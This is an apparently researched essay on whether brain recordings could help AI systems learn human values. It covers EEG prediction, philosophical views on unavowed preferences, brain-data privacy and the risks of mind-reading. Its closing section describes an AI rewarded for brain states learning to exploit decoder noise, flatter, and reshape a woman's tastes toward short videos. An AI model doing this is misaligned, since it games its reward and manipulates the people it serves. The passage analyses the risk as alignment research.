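For photographs that the model had not seen in training, the simulated and real EEG usually correlated at more than 0.6. But the brain responds to almost any picture with a similar series of waves, so a model could achieve a high correlation by reproducing their general shape, without predicting how responses to two pictures differ. In a harder test with 1,078 other pictures, the simulated size of a slow wave linked to emotion correlated at only 0.23 with people's ratings of how arousing the pictures were. Santos-Mayo and colleagues also advise extra caution when the input is text, because they trained the model on responses to pictures.

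Researchers can also predict some brain responses to words. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) cites evidence that the N400, an EEG response to words that do not fit their context, reliably correlates with how improbable each word is according to a language model.

If text could predict a brain response perfectly, recording the response would be pointless. Let t be the text a man is reading, x his brain recording and v what he values. If x can be calculated from t, then:

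P(v | t, x) = P(v | t)

The recording leaves the probabilities unchanged, because an AI with the text could have calculated the recording itself. In practice, AI models do not extract everything from text, so even a predictable signal might help a weak model. That may explain some of the gain Harada and Oseki found, but a better text model could provide the same help. A match between brains and language models does not guarantee a benefit either. One group found that a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, taken from language models, tracked the EEG of 123 people watching emotional videos, but the match did not provide an effective training signal.

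Brain data would add most where a person's response departs from the prediction:

Recorded response = response most people have + this person's usual difference + deviation for this topic + noise

Suppose a photograph of a large corner office produces a response of 3 units in most people. The man who denies caring about status responds to every picture 1 unit more strongly than average, so a model that accounted for this would predict 4. If his recorded response is 7, the extra 3 units might reveal something about him that text about people in general could not.

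Researchers would have to separate this deviation from the noise in his responses. If his responses to the same photograph vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 units, they would have to show it about 44 times to reduce the standard error of the average to 1.5 units (10/√44), half the size of the deviation. Boredom from seeing the photograph that often could change his response. Even a reliable deviation would need interpreting, since it could come from his having been fired in a similar office.

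An experiment with monkeys shows that brain recordings can contain information about individual preferences. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, researchers trained an agent on activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The agent predicted better than chance which of two options a monkey would choose, even when neither option was objectively better. A description of the options would not have been enough to predict those choices, and monkeys cannot describe their preferences in words. But the recordings came from groups of neurons inside the brain, and researchers could also have learned the monkey's preferences by watching it choose.

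### A direct test

Researchers could test whether brain data add anything to words and choices by recruiting volunteers who face a decision they are reluctant to discuss, such as whether to leave their employer or choose a grander job title over a higher salary. Each volunteer would share a year of messages and a record of past choices, tell an interviewer what they expected to do, and be paid to make a private forecast.

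The researchers would then record each volunteer's brain activity while they looked at job advertisements and other relevant material. Months later, employment records would show what they had done. The decoder would learn from the decisions of half the volunteers, not from their possibly biased reports. The researchers would use the other half to compare five models:

| Evidence given to the model | Purpose |
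|---|---|
| Messages, past choices, interview and private forecast | Baseline |
| Baseline and the person's own brain recording | Tests whether brain data help |
| Baseline and another volunteer's recording | Tests whether it matters whose brain it is |
| Baseline and simulated EEG | Tests whether text already predicts the useful part |
| Baseline, pupil size and heart rate | Tests whether cheaper signals do as well |

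*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) suggests how to score such comparisons case by case. It measures how much EEG reduces the error of each prediction, and whether the improvement depends on using the correctly matched recording. Suppose a model without EEG gives a 60% chance that a woman will resign, and she does. Adding her own recording would have raised the estimate to 70%, and adding a stranger's would have raised it to 69%. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, her recording reduces it from 0.51 to 0.36 and the stranger's reduces it to 0.37, so almost none of the improvement comes from her own brain activity.

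The test would need far more people than the experiments with 10 or 12. Suppose a model with brain data was right for 73% of people, a model without it was right for 70%, and for 15% of people only one of the two models was right. The researchers would need about 1,300 people in the test half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The private forecasts would help distinguish concealed preferences from disowned ones. A woman who tells the interviewer she is staying, but bets that she will leave, is concealing her plan. A man who bets that he will take the higher salary and then takes the grander title may have a disowned preference, or he may have changed his mind. The researchers should therefore focus on people whose private forecasts were wrong. A model that predicted the opposite of every forecast would be right about all of these people, so the brain data would also have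 to correct more predictions than it made wrong across the whole group.

If a person's own recording clearly beat all the alternatives, that would be strong evidence that brain data can provide information missing from text and choices. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a better scanner or decoder might still succeed. The volunteers might also be unusually open, since people with a lot to hide are unlikely to share a year of messages and agree to a brain scan.

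## Should an AI act on a preference the person does not avow?

A manager asks an AI assistant to choose 50 people to interview from 200 job applicants. She says she wants the strongest candidates whatever their race, and she means it. Half the applicants are Black and half are White, and the two groups are equally qualified. But in the past she has interviewed 30% of White applicants and only 20% of equally qualified Black applicants. An assistant that followed her instruction would pick about 25 people from each group, while one that copied her record would pick 30 White applicants and 20 Black applicants.

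Implicit measures predict an individual's behavior poorly. But suppose an IAT and a neural decoder both correctly showed that this manager prefers White applicants. The case for brain data would then depend on its fourth premise, that what the measurement recovers deserves weight as one of her values.

### Choices as the standard

On a strict revealed-preference view, people want whatever their choices imply. This view guards against experts who claim to know what is good for everyone else, and it is often sensible. For example, a man who says he loves opera but never goes probably doesn't want a season ticket.

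The view seems to imply that the assistant should copy the manager's record. But she also chose to tell the assistant to ignore race, and the view does not explain why her interview decisions should count for more than that choice. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) to inferring values from choices, because choices also reflect addictions, impulses and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. Economists have tried to fix this by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by correcting for biases to produce "laundered" preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which conditions distort a choice requires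 a judgement about what is good for people, which the choices themselves cannot supply.

### Desires a person stands behind

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to decide which of a person's desires count as the person's own. According to course notes from Pomona College, his 1971 paper on free will distinguishes three terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to move you to act. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but does not want to take the drug.

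An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. When they take the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks they can meaningfully say that the force that made them take it was not their own. A willing addict is delighted to have the craving, so it does reflect what they want.

The manager is like the unwilling addict, except that she doesn't know about her bias. She wants to decide based on qualifications, and she would presumably want to be rid of the bias if someone showed her the figures. On Frankfurt's view, the assistant should follow her instruction.

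Addiction is the clearest evidence against the fourth premise. A smoker who is trying to quit may not want anyone to satisfy their craving, even if the craving is the best predictor of what they will do tonight. A preference is therefore not one of a person's values just because a decoder identifies it accurately.

The assistant could still use the finding to help the manager do what she says she wants, by telling her about the 30% and the 20% and offering to hide applicants' names. Measuring a hidden preference can be useful even if the preference deserves no weight, because it can reveal a mistake. Here, though, the manager's hiring records would reveal the mistake much more cheaply than a scanner would.

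Frankfurt's view works less well when the second-order desire is the problem. A young man from a strict religious family might be attracted to men and sincerely wish he were not. His desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, but many people would say the attraction is more truly his than the wish to lose it. The Pomona notes also include the objection that a person can have desires about second-order desires too, so it is unclear why the hierarchy should stop there.

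### What a better-informed self would want

Other philosophers look to what a person would want if they knew more. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a version of this view that Peter Railton proposed in 1986. Railton imagines A+, an idealized version of a person, A, with complete knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek in A's actual situation.

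It matters that A+ gives advice instead of setting an example. A fully informed manager might see no need to hide the names on applications, because she would know exactly how each name affected her and could allow for it, but she would still want her actual self to hide them. A theory that copied what the idealized manager wants for herself would give the real one bad advice, an instance of the conditional fallacy.

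Full information would remove any bias that rests on false beliefs about Black applicants. But Railton's analysis concerns a person's own good, not what is morally right. If the manager simply felt more at ease with White colleagues and lost nothing by hiring them, her fully informed self, A+, might see no reason for her to change. The applicants' interests would have to enter the decision some other way. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) notes that some philosophers, including Lin, doubt that an account of welfare needs an idealized self.

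Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Under the conditions described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The AI would act on the wishes that most people would then share. Arbital presents this as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident they can align it, so it is not a proposal for an assistant that sorts applications.

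LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a further condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were". This condition helps the manager, who wishes to be fair, but it could harm the young man, who wishes to be someone else, unless knowing more would first change that wish.

In the debate over whether GPT-4 had largely solved the problem of specifying human values, one participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". One side meant what people report when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations, and GPT-4 or a random stranger could supply those answers. The other side meant what people would value after idealized reflection, and working that out might require moral ideas as hard to come up with as new scientific theories.

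The manager's brain recording shows how she reacts now, which differs from what she reports and may differ just as much from what she would conclude after long reflection. The recording could inform that reflection, but someone would still have to decide how the reflection should go.

There is no agreed procedure for deciding whether an AI should act on a preference the person does not avow. In one philosopher's example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. Reading it might count as gaining insight or as brainwashing, and asking the readers afterwards wouldn't settle which, because they would all approve. The same philosopher thinks that people's values, beliefs and habits are entangled, and that the choice of procedure partly determines which values result. If goals were instead written down in one place in the brain, a good enough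 scanner could read them, and there would be no need to work out what people would want under ideal conditions.

### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target, because people's preferences come from their values and reasons. They think an AI should follow the standards appropriate to its role. For an AI that sorts job applications, those standards would presumably include judging applicants by their qualifications and obeying the law against discrimination.

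This gives a firmer answer in the manager's case than the other views do, because the answer no longer depends on what she wants. Even if she saw the figures, endorsed her bias and told the assistant to favour White applicants, it would have grounds to refuse. On Frankfurt's view the bias would then be truly hers, but an AI would not be obliged to harm the applicants by acting on it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already align AI systems with standards of this kind. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their ratings are evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences.

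A general-purpose assistant has no single narrow task, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant never assumes it knows for certain what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without itself deciding which is best. It also recognises that a person's values can take priority over a passing request, and it respects other people's values.

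Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how their values fit together. Someone who asks for help with their health may care about vitality and joy more than about living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues criticise plain text as well as preferences. For example, when a student wants the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" does not determine whether an assistant should provide them, refuse or explain the concepts.

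That criticism offers little support for using brain data, because a scan would add data without the structure that Edelman and colleagues think text lacks. One remedy they favour is interviewing people about what they attend to when making important choices. They acknowledge, however, that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to set the standards collectively, but accepted standards can be unjust. A century ago, many American employers would have considered rejecting Black applicants part of the job.

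In private matters, standards for the role often leave the choice to the person. For example, the woman who can't describe the haircut she wants would endorse it if she saw it, and it harms no one else, so her hidden preference deserves nearly full weight. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend for preferences people can't put into words than for preferences they reject.

### Wishes suppressed under pressure

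The best case for counting preferences that people do not avow is that social pressure can make people hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification": misrepresenting what one wants because of how others might react. He argues that a government can appear popular for decades although most people privately dislike it, as happened in parts of eastern Europe before 1989. An AI that learned people's values from what they published there would have served the government rather than the people.

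Most of Kuran's dissenters know what they want, so an anonymous survey or a conversation with someone they trust could reveal it. The young man is a harder case because he has come to share the opinion of those around him. An assistant that deferred to his stated wish might help him find a course that promises to change his sexuality, which could do him serious harm. Giving his hidden preference some weight seems much better.

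But a decoder would find a strong and lasting desire that he disowns, just as it would in the unwilling addict. The addict rejects her craving because of what the drug does to her, while the young man rejects his attraction largely because of what other people have taught him to think of it. The manager's bias is different because acting on it would harm the applicants. Measuring how strongly someone wants something is not enough to make these judgements about causes and consequences.

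Pressure can also be so effective that it leaves no hidden wish to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on preferences that adapt to what is available. A woman who grew up where universities exclude women may show no desire to study in her words, her choices or her brain activity, so brain data would not help an AI detect that she has lost anything.

An assistant can take a hidden preference into account without obeying it. It can give the manager her figures and let her respond. Telling the young man what a decoder had found would be reckless, especially if his family could read the conversation, but the assistant could give him accurate information about sexuality without pushing him towards any particular life.

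### People who would rather not say

The employee who secretly hopes to be passed over for promotion is aware of this preference. He would probably endorse it on reflection, so most of these theories would count it as his. But he would also endorse his wish to keep it private, so taking his preferences seriously is a reason not to extract this one.

An AI could reveal an employee's secret wish to leave his job just by acting on it. If the company's assistant stopped giving him work on next year's projects, his manager might soon guess why. An assistant that worked only for him could use the same information to help him find another job, if he had asked for that help.

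Asking for consent is necessary, but it can put pressure on people because a refusal can reveal what they want to hide. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees secretly plan to leave, and the company offers everyone a voluntary brain scan that would detect such plans. All 200 refuse, as do 80 of the 800 who plan to stay. Anyone who refuses has a 71% chance of planning to leave (200 out of 280), compared with 20% before the offer. A refusal reveals more when people with nothing to hide are more willing to agree. To protect those who refuse, the company would have to avoid learning who they were, or not offer the scan.

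Consenting to a recording also does not mean consenting to everything someone might later infer from it. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes a report in which the UN Secretary-General warns that signals from a gaming headset could one day become evidence in court. The report calls for informed consent, scientific validation and a ban on coercive uses of neurotechnology.

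The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on the subject in September 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group argues that protecting each person's data is not enough, because companies can reuse recordings across devices, models and cloud services. According to *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group recommends stronger protection for both brain data and the inferences drawn from them. In the manager's case, this would cover the recording and the conclusion that she is biased. The group also wants to protect people from disproportionate control when others use such inferences in important decisions.

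Lawmakers disagree about whether to regulate the data by its source or by its use. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind* (2026) notes that California, Colorado and Montana have laws that specifically protect brain data. But the World Economic Forum (2025) points out that heart rate can indicate stress and eye movements can reveal attention, so a law limited to brain data would miss equally sensitive inferences. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours laws based on use, partly because they would leave basic researchers freer to share data.

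Rules about how information is used fit hidden preferences better than rules about its source, because a language model that worked out the employee's plans from his emails would invade his privacy about as much as a scanner would. But rules about the source may be easier to enforce, since an inspector can detect a headset more easily than an inference made by a model.

### Whether to build mind-reading at all

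In 2026 a critic of a company that collects brain recordings argued that people should not build such datasets, fund mind-reading technology or sell their own brain data. The critic thinks the technology would mainly help those who rule without consent, because detecting disloyalty is very useful to a dictator but of little use to colleagues who enjoy working together. Companies with good intentions cannot keep the technology to themselves, because their trained staff, datasets and suppliers make it easier for others to develop.

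Kuran's explanation of sudden revolutions shows how much a dictator could gain from decoding hidden preferences. Suppose ten officials would each join a protest once enough others had joined. The boldest would protest alone, the next needs one other protester, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. When the boldest protests, the other nine soon follow. But if the ruler uses a decoder to find and remove the official who needs just one other protester, the boldest will protest alone, because everyone left needs at least two. Hiding what they want protects these officials until it is safe to act.

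Some people replied that voters could use mind-reading to check whether candidates were honest, and that it could free wrongly convicted people. Others doubted that powerful people would submit to a test they did not control. Another reply was that today's devices may only work when people deliberately concentrate on words, and may never catch someone who is hiding a thought.

The technical reply is the most convincing for now, because people in one brain-imaging experiment easily hid what they knew by moving their fingers and toes. But it undermines the case for using brain data to learn values. A decoder good enough to find preferences that people deny having could probably find disloyalty too, so the proposed benefit is likely to bring the danger with it.

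### Rewarding an AI for brain states

Even with a person's full consent, an AI might learn to manipulate the signal from their brain activity. The risk is greatest when developers reward the AI for producing that activity rather than using it only as information about the person.

Suppose an assistant can phrase a recommendation in 100 equally useful ways, and a decoder scores a woman's brain response to each with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. The highest-scoring phrasing will be about 2.5 points above the average by luck alone, and training would reinforce it anyway. If flattery or suspense reliably raises the score, the assistant will learn to use it. Models trained on written ratings also learn to flatter people, but a person can think again before giving a rating and has much less control over how their brain responds in the first half second.

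The AI may also change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users, in which changes to people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They propose treating preferences as part of the situation an AI acts on:

P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and b is their beliefs. The marked symbols are their values at the next step, which depend on the current values, the AI's action a, and how the system presents things, m. An AI can therefore earn a higher score by satisfying someone's preferences or by changing them.

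For example, an assistant might fill a woman's evenings with short videos until she prefers them to the books she used to read:

| How she spends an evening | Value by her original tastes | Value by her tastes after a month of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 | 3 |
| Short videos | 4 | 9 |

An assistant that maximises her later ratings will choose the videos, while one that respects her original tastes will leave her to read. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues found that existing training methods make this choice implicitly. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour a person's earlier preferences, while RLHF favours their judgement after the interaction.

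Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. The rule excludes the videos, because she would originally have valued them less than reading. Kanwal and Tran object that in practice the rule would often lead an AI to do nothing. They would instead require that the person endorse the outcome afterwards. The videos would pass that test because she now likes them, so Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs.

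Telling someone the result of a measurement can also change their preferences. A man who has always denied caring about status might be told that a decoder detected a craving for it, come to see himself that way, and take the job with the grander title. Researchers who checked the decoder against his later choices would then count it as accurate, even if it was wrong at first. They could avoid this by withholding the result until he had chosen.
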